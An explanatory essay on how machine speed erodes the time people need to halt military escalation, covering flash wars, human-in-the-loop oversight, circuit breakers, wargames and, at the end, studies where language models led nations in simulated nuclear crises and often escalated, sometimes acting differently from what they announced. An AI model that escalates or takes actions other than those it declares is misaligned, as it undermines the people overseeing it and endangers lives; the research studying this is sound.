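# Physical Friction, Machine Speed and the Control of AI-Driven Escalation

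## Friction, escalation and the time a person needs to intervene

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and for most of history the slowness of moving things has helped people to control it. A warship sailing at 30 knots, about 56 kilometres an hour, needs most of a day to reach a target 500 nautical miles away, and its government can call it back for nearly all of that time. A computer program that sells shares or deletes a file acts in milliseconds. Armed forces, trading firms and hackers now leave more of their decisions to software, some of it built on artificial intelligence (AI), so people may no longer have time to notice a mistake and stop it.

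### What counts as escalation

Using heavier weapons, attacking new kinds of target or expanding into new territory can escalate a conflict. The size of the escalation depends on each side's perception, since one side may consider an act routine while the other thinks it crosses a line. Strategists therefore classify cases by what the people involved meant to do.

Deliberate escalation is a step that a government knows is escalatory and takes anyway, as Germany did in 1917 when it let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but whoever takes it does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory, as happened in Korea in the autumn of 1950. United Nations forces drove north while American leaders discounted the chance that China would fight, and China sent in its army. Accidental escalation starts with an act nobody intended,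 such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, and British bombers attacked Berlin the following night.

The same distinctions apply to machines. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a naval blockade of uncrewed weapons that fire on any foreign vessel or aircraft that comes within a set distance. Escalation would be accidental if a software fault made one of them fire at a ship still outside that distance. It would be inadvertent if the defenders saw the blockade as purely protective but the approaching navy took the switch to automatic fire as a threat. Sacks points out that the uncertainty in a Cold War standoff came from human psychology and third parties; with autonomous weapons, it also comes from how the code behaves.

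How much extra time helps depends on whether the escalation is accidental, deliberate or inadvertent. After an accident, it lets someone halt the event or explain it before the other side responds. Before a deliberate step, it does little more than allow second thoughts. It may not help with inadvertent escalation, because people who don't know that anything is wrong have no reason to use the time to intervene. In 1950, for example, Beijing signaled too subtly that it would intervene in Korea, and Washington did not understand.

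A commentary published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That is a fair reading of the past, but people in most of those crises had hours or days to hold back.

### Friction as an obstacle and as a safeguard

The military use of the word "friction" comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer and theorist of the early nineteenth century. He wrote in *On War* that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He pictures a traveller who expects an easy end to his day's journey but has to contend with missing horses, hills, bad roads and a dark night. Similar small troubles pile up in an army. Fog keeps a report from reaching the general, and rain makes a battalion march for eight hours instead of three. People also cause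 friction through fear and exhaustion, and any individual in a battalion can hold up the rest.

Physical friction is the delay and effort that distance, mass, fuel, supply, weather and terrain impose. It is narrower than Clausewitz's friction because it excludes fear, confusion and most bad luck. Clausewitz treats friction as something a general must know in order to overcome it where he can. But anyone worried about escalation has reason to value some of it, because a commander can still recall a column that is stuck in the mud.

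Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, argues that sensors, networks, autonomy and computing appear to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others, and may introduce new ones. A drone pilot doesn't have to wait for a scout to ride back with a report, but depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. For control, it matters which delays disappear and whether a person was using them to intervene.

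### Which steps AI shortens

Any military action, and most other kinds, involves five steps: sensing a situation, deciding what to do, preparing the means, moving them into place, and carrying out the action. AI mainly helps with the first two steps and with the planning in the third, such as matching weapons to targets. It can do much less to make a ship travel faster.

In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, collects some before-and-after times from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited it with getting threat intelligence to a cockpit in two or three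 seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Both officers were describing tools that their own forces use, and Cooper's range is too broad to tie to any one task. Conley's figure covers only the delivery of a warning to an aircrew, a step where greater speed clearly protects people.

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have had longer than that for each target, since many teams work at once and planners may have prepared targets well in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), called the time that operators have to review targets "exceedingly small" and expected mistakes to follow. He also doubted that the speed had achieved what leaders wanted, because he thought they had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory.

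Faster decisions shorten an action most when carrying it out takes little time. Suppose AI cuts a two-hour decision to two seconds. For the warship, the time from the start of deliberation to arrival falls by about a tenth, from 18.7 hours to 16.7. For a program that acts in milliseconds, the total time falls from about two hours to about two seconds, a roughly 3,600-fold reduction.

Physical friction also causes less delay once forces are in position. After a destroyer has made the 16.7-hour voyage, the only physical delay left is the flight time of its missiles. Moving forces forward in a crisis, often meant as a show of resolve, therefore leaves less time for anyone who may later want to intervene.

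### The time a person needs

Stopping an action has steps of its own. A person must notice that something is happening, understand what it is, decide what to do and transmit an order, and then the order must take effect. Oversight is possible only if all of this fits into the time before the harm becomes irreversible:

*noticing + understanding + deciding + transmitting + taking effect < time to irreversible harm*

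At 30 knots, the warship covers 500 nautical miles in 500 ÷ 30, or about 16.7 hours. If the five steps of intervention take two hours in all, including time to check the intelligence, wake a minister and reach the captain, officials can finish with about 14.7 hours to spare. They could even begin when the ship was 60 nautical miles from its target and still finish as it arrived, but that would leave no margin for delay.

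An intercontinental ballistic missile flies for about half an hour, so if the same two-hour review began at launch, it would end about 90 minutes after impact. Cutting the review to 20 minutes would not help the side that fired, because nobody can recall such a missile in flight. That side has to finish its review before launch. The other side's leaders have at most half an hour to judge whether a warning is genuine.

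The table compares the two-hour review with rough times in other domains. The times for sea, land, air and ship defence are simply distance divided by speed. The others are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Domain | Action | Time to first effect | Does a two-hour review fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | A warship covers 500 nautical miles at 30 knots | About 17 hours | Yes |
| Land | A brigade drives 200 km at 20 km an hour | About 10 hours | Yes |
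| Air | A strike aircraft flies 1,000 nautical miles at 500 knots | About 2 hours | Only just |
| Nuclear | An intercontinental missile flies to its target | About 30 minutes | No |
| Ship defence | A low-flying missile crosses the last 15 nautical miles at near the speed of sound | About 90 seconds | No |
| Markets | A program places a trade | Milliseconds or less | No |
| Cyber | Malicious code runs on one machine | Milliseconds to seconds | No, though spread through a network can take hours or days |
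| Information | Someone posts a false report | Seconds | No, though wide spread can take hours |

Irreversible harm can come long after the first effect. An exchange may be able to cancel a bad trade, a company with good backups can restore its files, and a newspaper can correct a story, but nobody can undo a death. So a fast domain is not always the most dangerous one. The table also leaves out preparation time. An intruder may spend months getting into a network before the code runs, and defenders who look in the right place have those months to intervene.

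A single fast act is easier to tolerate than a cascade, in which each automated reaction triggers the next. If each reaction takes one second and a supervisor needs five minutes to complete all five steps, 300 reactions occur in that time. This is why people fear a "flash war", a hypothetical conflict that grows through interacting automated systems before people can intervene.

### In the loop and on the loop

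Engineers and lawyers distinguish between such systems with a human in the loop, which cannot act until a person approves, and those with a human on the loop, which act by themselves but can be stopped by a person. An in-the-loop system waits for its operator's decision, so the operator cannot miss the deadline, although a hurried operator may approve an action without understanding it. An on-the-loop system keeps running while the operator works through the five steps, so the operator may intervene too late.

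Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. "In the loop" roughly corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon, which DoD (2023) defines as one intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which must be designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This requirement expresses the inequality above without specifying a number of seconds.

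The DoD policy also exempts some operator-supervised weapons from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The exempt weapons include those that defend crewed ships and bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The exception exists because an incoming missile may be only 90 seconds away, but it also means that the lighter procedure applies where a supervisor has the least time to act.

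Hardware alone doesn't determine whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can fly the whole mission while a person watches. According to Just Security's account of a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator in practice makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. An army that found this too slow could presumably change the procedure without buying a new drone.

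An approval can also become outdated before the attack takes place. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers searching for them one by one. In this case physical friction weakens control, because the facts behind the approval can change during the same delay that leaves time to cancel the attack.

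Official descriptions blur these differences. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The official may be right about current practice, since no public report shows the United States fielding an offensive weapon of that kind, but the directive allows for such weapons. The directive may also change, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite it.

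Much of the AI in the Iran war fits neither phrase well. The Maven Smart System, the targeting software that US forces used there, is a decision-support system that analyses data and recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. That person is formally in the loop, but *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. An approver with only a few seconds can authorise an action before completing "understanding", and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes that more likely.

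### How to judge a brake

Where people cannot act fast enough, designers can decide in advance when a process should stop. A circuit breaker is a rule or device that pauses or limits a process when it crosses a set threshold. A kill switch stops a system entirely once someone or something triggers it. Weapons policy includes similar safeguards. In 2012 DoD required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms select no new targets after losing communications, which covers the case where a stop order cannot get through. The 2023 text of the policy, published by CNAS (2023) with notes by Paul Scharre, requires an autonomous weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator again.

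Such rules are easy to write, and their existence proves little. Evidence that one works has to answer three questions.

A brake must act before irreversible harm occurs, so a switch that an operator reaches a minute too late has failed even if it works perfectly. A brake can also trip too early. If a navy's defences shut down at every false alarm, the navy will soon disconnect the alarm.

A brake may move a process elsewhere instead of stopping it. Traders who cannot sell on one exchange may sell on another, and people who cannot forward a rumour in one app can paste it into the next. A count taken only where the brake was applied will miss this activity and overstate the brake's effect.

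A pause does some good if people use it to find the error, correct the false report or talk to the other side. If the same sell orders return when trading reopens, the halt has only postponed the fall in prices. In a war, a pause may even make the next round worse, because both sides can use it to rearm.

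## Theories of speed and escalation

Suppose two rival navies send drone swarms into the same strait during a crisis. Sunlight glints off a wave, and one swarm's software classifies the flash as a rocket launch. The swarm scatters and takes aim. The other swarm's software classifies this movement as the start of an attack and fires, and the first swarm fires back. Within seconds the two countries are fighting, though neither government ordered an attack.

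Altmann and Sauer (2017) warned of this kind of flash war in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Nobody has observed one, so the case for expecting it rests on theory and on comparisons with other automated systems.

### The flash war argument

Each navy in the example knows when its own swarm is programmed to open fire, but not when its rival's is. Armed forces keep such code secret and can't rehearse with an enemy, so nobody can test beforehand how the two swarms will interact. Altmann and Sauer consider it technically impossible to foresee every outcome.

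The programs also react to each other's reactions. An evasive turn or a shot becomes new data for the other side, so real hostile acts soon obscure the original mistake. A supervisor who looks at the screen ten seconds later sees a genuine attack and has good reason to let the software continue.

Keeping a person in the loop would break this chain, but it takes time. Altmann and Sauer think people could stay involved only where a few seconds of communication delay and a few minutes of thought would not lose the battle. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reaction time, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider. Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous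 weapons. He told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the result could be an "arms race in speed", in which armies automate even if they would rather not.

No outside authority can stop both sides once fighting starts. Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone, as one did during the 2010 flash crash, but battlefields have no such fail-safe, as Scharre pointed out in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). In *Preventing a flash war* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law), Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a treaty that would build the same circuit breaker into both sides' weapons. They admit that an aggressor might learn to stay just below the threshold that triggers it.

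Without a referee, each side has to decide for itself to stop. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, even though both would gain if they cooperated. Both countries want the exchange to end, but whichever stops firing first is exposed to attack by the other.

The argument holds only if all these conditions are met. Altmann and Sauer accept that it does not apply against an opponent without autonomous weapons. It also depends on designers programming swarms to shoot back when in doubt, though they could program them to withdraw instead. A drone has no life to protect, so its owner can let it hold fire longer than a soldier would, especially if the drone is cheap. A navy has less freedom to let its swarm hold fire when the swarm is protecting a crewed ship.

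Secrecy may also make leaders more careful. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that fast autonomous weapons could tempt a government to strike first (summarised in Grauer 2020, *Article Review 137*). He added that the same government might hesitate, because it could not be sure that its own weapons would work or how the enemy's would respond. This hesitation could prevent a deliberate attack, but not an accidental one started by a swarm that misclassifies a flash of sunlight.

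### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, gave a more general reason to expect such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by their complexity and how tightly they are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack to stop or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely shuts down the rest. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning that they will happen eventually however careful the staff are.

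Perrow's leading example was Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light made it appear closed. Operators misjudged how much water the reactor held and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor and fairly ordinary, but the staff could not see how the faults were connected until the damage had begun. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact.

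Two hostile swarms fit Perrow's description closely, since together they form a complex and tightly coupled system that nobody designed as a whole. A group at Berkeley challenged his pessimism, finding that constant training and overlapping checks kept accidents rare on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, which are also complex and fast. But carrier crews repeat the same launches and landings thousands of times, and opposing swarms would get no such practice together.

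Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen eventually but gives no rate, so one could come next year or next century. Analysts can also disagree about how tightly coupled a system is.

### Richardson's equations

In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon produced a runaway loop. According to Defense One, one program always set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, while the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268, and a textbook about flies eventually cost more than $23 million. Reaching $23 million from a starting price of $100 takes 52 rounds.

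The climb would last 52 days if the programs updated once a day, but less than a minute if they updated every second. The price would keep rising in either case because the multiplier is above 1, but a person would have far less time to notice the faster climb. Altmann and Sauer report that in the actual case, one seller intervened before anybody had bought the book.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, had applied similar reasoning to arms races between the world wars. He described two countries with a pair of equations:

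*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament, and *dx/dt* and *dy/dt* are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure how strongly cost and fatigue restrain each country as its own arsenal grows. The constants *g* and *h* represent hostility that exists regardless of the other side's arms.

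Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The second eventually adds *l/b* units in response, and the first answers that increase with another *(k/a) × (l/b)* units. Each full round therefore multiplies the previous increase by *kl/ab*, just as each round of pricing multiplied the textbook's price by 1.268. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, each increase is smaller than the last and both countries settle at a stable level. If *kl* is greater, the increases get larger and both countries' arms grow without limit.

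If technology makes everything *s* times faster, including restraint, the condition *ab > kl* becomes *s²ab > s²kl*, which is equivalent. The countries reach the same result sooner. But if technology speeds up only the reactions, the condition becomes *ab > s²kl*, which fails if *s* is large enough.

Invented numbers illustrate the difference. With *a = b = 1*, *k = l = 0.5* and *g = h = 1*, *ab* is 1 and *kl* is 0.25, so the system is stable and both countries settle at 2 units. If a crisis pushes each country to 4, they fall back to about 2.7 after two units of time and 2.01 after ten. Tripling only the reactions gives *k = l = 1.5* and *kl* = 2.25, which makes the system unstable. Starting from 4 again, both countries reach about 14 after two units of time and nearly 890 after ten.

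If only the first country triples its reactions, *kl* is 0.75 and the system stays stable, but the countries settle at 10 and 6 units instead of 2 each. One side's automation therefore uses up most of the margin of stability, and the system may become unstable if the second side does the same.

In a crisis, software can easily speed up both detection and return fire. Most restraint comes from people who doubt a report, telephone the other side or worry about the consequences, and they still work at human speed. Designers can automate some restraint too, for example by limiting how many shots a weapon may fire before it needs permission to continue.

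Richardson wrote his equations for arms races that lasted years, so applying them to an exchange of fire is only an analogy. In the equations, *x* can grow for ever, but a real ship runs out of missiles. The coefficients are fixed, but a government can choose to react less strongly halfway through a crisis. Each side also sees the other's true strength, so neither can bluff or conceal its strength. Richardson knew that choice was missing, and described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. A weapon that automatically returns fire fits that description better than any government of his time did.

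### Whether slowness is safe

Slowness can do harm, but Altmann and Sauer end their article by calling "some remainder of human slowness" a good thing. They have in mind the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War, when people used the minutes or hours available to check whether an attack was real.

Richardson's equations show this once each country responds to old information. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied a version in which both countries respond to past levels of armament. The lag might represent intelligence work, parliamentary debate or factory construction. They proved that even when *ab* exceeds *kl*, the balance becomes unstable once the lag passes a threshold. That threshold is a third as long as an earlier researcher had calculated. Beyond it, each country keeps correcting for a situation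 that no longer exists, and the swings in armament grow.

For the stable example above, their formula puts the threshold for the lag at about 1.05 units of time. If all four coefficients become ten times larger, the threshold falls to about 0.105. So speeding up reaction and restraint equally is harmless only if the lag shrinks as well. A committee that takes one unit of time to read the intelligence, which was just quick enough before, would now be far too slow.

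The outbreak of the First World War is the classic case of slow machinery that people struggled to stop. Russia needed longer to assemble its army, so Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight. Thousands of trains had to run to a timetable that staff officers had spent years preparing. The plan also required German troops to capture the Belgian city of Liège within days, so mobilisation led almost directly to an invasion. In the 1960s the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen.

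The strongest evidence for Taylor comes from the evening of 1 August 1914. A misleading telegram from London suggested that Britain might stay neutral if Germany left France alone, and Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The Kaiser did hold back a division due to enter Luxembourg but released it a few hours later, when London made clear it had made no such offer.

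Historians have raised serious objections. General von Staabs, who had run the German army's railway section, argued in a 1925 book that he could have turned most of the army east by mid-August, though he had his department's reputation to defend. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled Russia's general mobilisation on 29 July after a telegram from the Kaiser, then ordered it again the next day, so a ruler could still stop the process. France kept its troops about ten kilometres from the German border while it prepared. Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian, argued in 1990 that the leading politicians understood what mobilisation would mean and still went ahead. Fritz Fischer, a German historian, had gone further in the 1960s, arguing that Germany's leaders had been willing to risk a general war to achieve their aims.

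The objections weaken the claim that timetables caused the war, but the timetables still made it risky to halt mobilisation once it had begun. A country that stopped halfway would have had troops and trains scattered across its territory while its rival continued to mobilise. Mobilisation took days, but that time was of little use to leaders who thought pausing was too dangerous. Delay therefore helps only if leaders can still stop and are willing to accept the consequences.

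Slow preparation can encourage haste, because the side that starts first gains a lead. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the underlying fear with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he guesses that the householder thinks so.

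A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how weapons change this fear. Suppose a country loses nothing in peace, 60 units in a war it starts and 100 in a war that begins with an enemy surprise attack. Attacking looks better than waiting only if the country thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 per cent. If faster weapons reduce its loss in a war it starts to 20, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. Its rival can make the same calculation, which gives each of them more reason to expect an attack.

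The same calculation favors waiting if the enemy can retaliate with full force after being hit. Starting the war may then bring a loss of 95, so attacking makes sense only when an enemy attack is almost certain. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, therefore emphasizes second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that a country expects to survive an attack. He argues that governments confident in these forces have less reason to hand dangerous decisions to machines. Governments that fear losing a conventional war within hours may instead adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or let junior commanders decide.

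Speed can also reduce the fear. Horowitz notes that software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to think before impact. That benefit depends on reliable alarms, and engineers would have to train the software largely on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones.

### Objections from the sceptics

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023), a scholar of military technology, doubts that war will run at machine speed. Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds where companies have plenty of representative data and clear goals. A ride-sharing firm can learn from many earlier trips, but wars are rare, enemies try to mislead, and governments often disagree about their own goals. As prediction gets easier, good data and human judgement become more valuable, so the friction moves to the people who collect data, maintain software and decide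 what the system is for. Lindsay expects armies that adopt AI to become more bureaucratic and harder to manage.

He draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could test such a system under realistic conditions before it was needed in a war. He added that armies usually make software reliable by repairing it in the field, and a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. He also doubted that anyone could prove the software correct. Tools for such proofs have improved greatly since then, but a proof only shows that software meets its specification, and nobody can fully specify what an unknown enemy will do.

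Some of Lindsay's scepticism now looks dated. He joked that war at machine speed is always ten years away, yet AI has already sped up US strikes in the Iran war. People still approved the targets, so the campaign was not the autonomous exchange he doubted. Parnas's argument is also a reason not to be complacent. If armies can't test such software properly, they might sensibly refuse to use it, but if they use it anyway, accidents become more likely. Horowitz expects most militaries to be cautious because they want weapons that work and their leaders dislike losing control. Work's remark about less scrupulous rivals suggests this caution may not last.

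Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, questions whether technology causes escalation. *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (Talmadge, 2019) examined three Cold War cases and found little sign that new technology was the main cause of otherwise avoidable escalation. According to Grauer, the technologies in the study included precise targeting and attacks on an enemy's command systems, and governments had usually chosen them to serve political and military aims that were already pushing towards escalation. Talmadge therefore treats technology as an intervening variable, which can strengthen the effect of another cause but rarely starts escalation itself.

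Her finding is a good reason to examine governments' aims before blaming their software. A state that wants to threaten its rival's nuclear forces will look for ways to do it, with or without AI. But three cases cannot rule out rare events, and in the Cold War people made the decisions to escalate. Technology that only speeds up escalation can still matter a great deal if it removes the hours in which a dispute might have calmed down.

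Theory cannot determine how large Richardson's coefficients would be for two real forces, or how often commanders would let software fire without their approval. Horowitz concludes that both the alarming and the reassuring arguments about AI and nuclear stability are logical, and that there is too little evidence to choose between them.

Records of past wars help only a little. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. They found that large wars become large mainly because the fighting intensifies. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, while wars between states remained at risk of growing further. A tenfold rise in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall, quite unlike the smooth climb in Richardson's unstable case. But only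 18 of the interstate conflicts lasted long enough for this comparison, and yearly totals cannot show what happened within an hour.

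## Wargames and simulated crises

Wargames can show what happens within a single hour of a crisis, which yearly death tolls cannot. Organisers describe an invented crisis to players acting as ministers or generals, then record the orders the players give as events unfold. When several groups play versions that differ in one detail, the organisers can compare the groups' choices to see whether that detail affected them.

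Wargame players know that nobody will die, and have come to play, so they may act where a real government would wait. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, list this bias towards action among the things organisers struggle to control. They add that most games are too small to support firm statistical conclusions.

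### Human players

The most direct evidence on speed comes from a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND. The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, which turned a technical setting into a kind of threat. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

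RAND called the work exploratory, and it is based on one game with no slower version for comparison. The game makes the flash war argument more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the escalation would have happened at a slower pace.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes games from 2023 that had a comparison group. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, led "Green State" in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, "Purple State", over one of Green's allies. The organisers scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever the players did. By the third round, Purple had attacked Green's airfields, intelligence satellites and early-warning radars with conventional weapons.

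CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its forces, and the other knew only that Purple had some AI. CSIS found no significant difference in how the groups combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military steps, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear war. In the third round, however, the players who lacked the information chose a stronger but still conventional military response, hoping to make up for what they didn't know.

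CSIS presents these results as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory, but 29 players are too few to support that conclusion. With about 15 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a difference of roughly one standard deviation, which is a very large effect by social science standards. The groups also differed in what they knew about Purple's AI. Events moved at the same speed in both rooms, so the games could not have produced a flash war.

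The players' discussions are more useful for understanding control. Those who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking the systems that helped its leaders decide, to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond. But CSIS warns that blinding a nuclear rival might set off a "dead hand", a fast automated launch system of the kind the Soviet Union developed.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a much larger set of games, in which 580 players faced a crisis where cyber weaknesses could affect the command of nuclear forces. Fear of such a weakness gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Schneider and colleagues saw a greater danger in overconfidence, because players who believed they could disable a rival's command system planned more aggressive attacks on that rival's nuclear forces. To a lesser extent, players who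 knew their own system was vulnerable favoured automating it or giving junior commanders advance authority to launch, because they feared losing control.

### A misfire written into the script

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, designed a game about an AI-enabled weapon on a warship. The players' briefing (Hoover Institution, 2023) sets the crisis in 2026, when Chinese aircraft are flying into Taiwan's air defence zone more often and in larger numbers. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts then meet a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

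*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in this crisis. Their priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation with China. In the first half of the game, each team recommended rules for using the new weapon. The organisers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it.

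Neither detail had a detectable effect on what the teams chose. That is a little worrying, since a less accurate weapon with less practised operators would seem to call for tighter rules. In the second half, the president had switched on the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. The teams then learned either that China wanted to escalate or that it wanted to keep the status quo. This did change their choices, unlike the details about the weapon and its operators.

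Joshua Keating, a journalist at Vox, joined a later session in the autumn of 2025, in which the players advised China's president. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a naval commander's request to turn on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of all the ships in the region. The hub had never been used in combat and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but it might save a few seconds in an attack. After a tense discussion, Keating's group switched it on but required a person to approve any shot. Every other group also kept a human in the loop, and according to Keating they held to that choice however dangerous the crisis became.

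The script had the system fire anyway, and a few days later in the scenario it malfunctioned and killed Americans on a US vessel. The organisers had planned this failure beforehand, so it can't be used to infer a failure rate. The session is evidence about what careful people choose when they have time to talk. The players could discuss the system at length, even though its purpose was to save seconds. Operators on a real ship would have no such discussion before each shot, and automation bias might lead them to approve whatever the screen recommended.

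The scripted malfunction also suggests that a software setting alone may not keep a person in the loop. A separate physical lock on the trigger would be harder for a software fault to bypass.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also replaced the players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear war. The models tested have long been superseded, so the study matters mainly because it started the debate.

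Lamparth and colleagues also had three models, all now obsolete, play the Hoover game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The models also wrote imaginary discussions between the players, which the researchers found implausibly harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

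The fullest study of more recent models is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

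In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and announced what they intended to do. Each then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, and the program revealed both actions at once. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

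An accident rule simulated malfunctions and unauthorised acts. Whenever a model chose an action valued at 125 or more, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had judged the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was accidental.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level. When a model played a copy of itself, each side is counted separately.

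| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, which does not require detonating one. Payne also reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 per cent of games, but that figure counts any game with an action valued at 450 or more. Two such actions, threatening cities (850) and giving a final warning (950), are only threats, so the share of games in which nuclear weapons were used may be lower.

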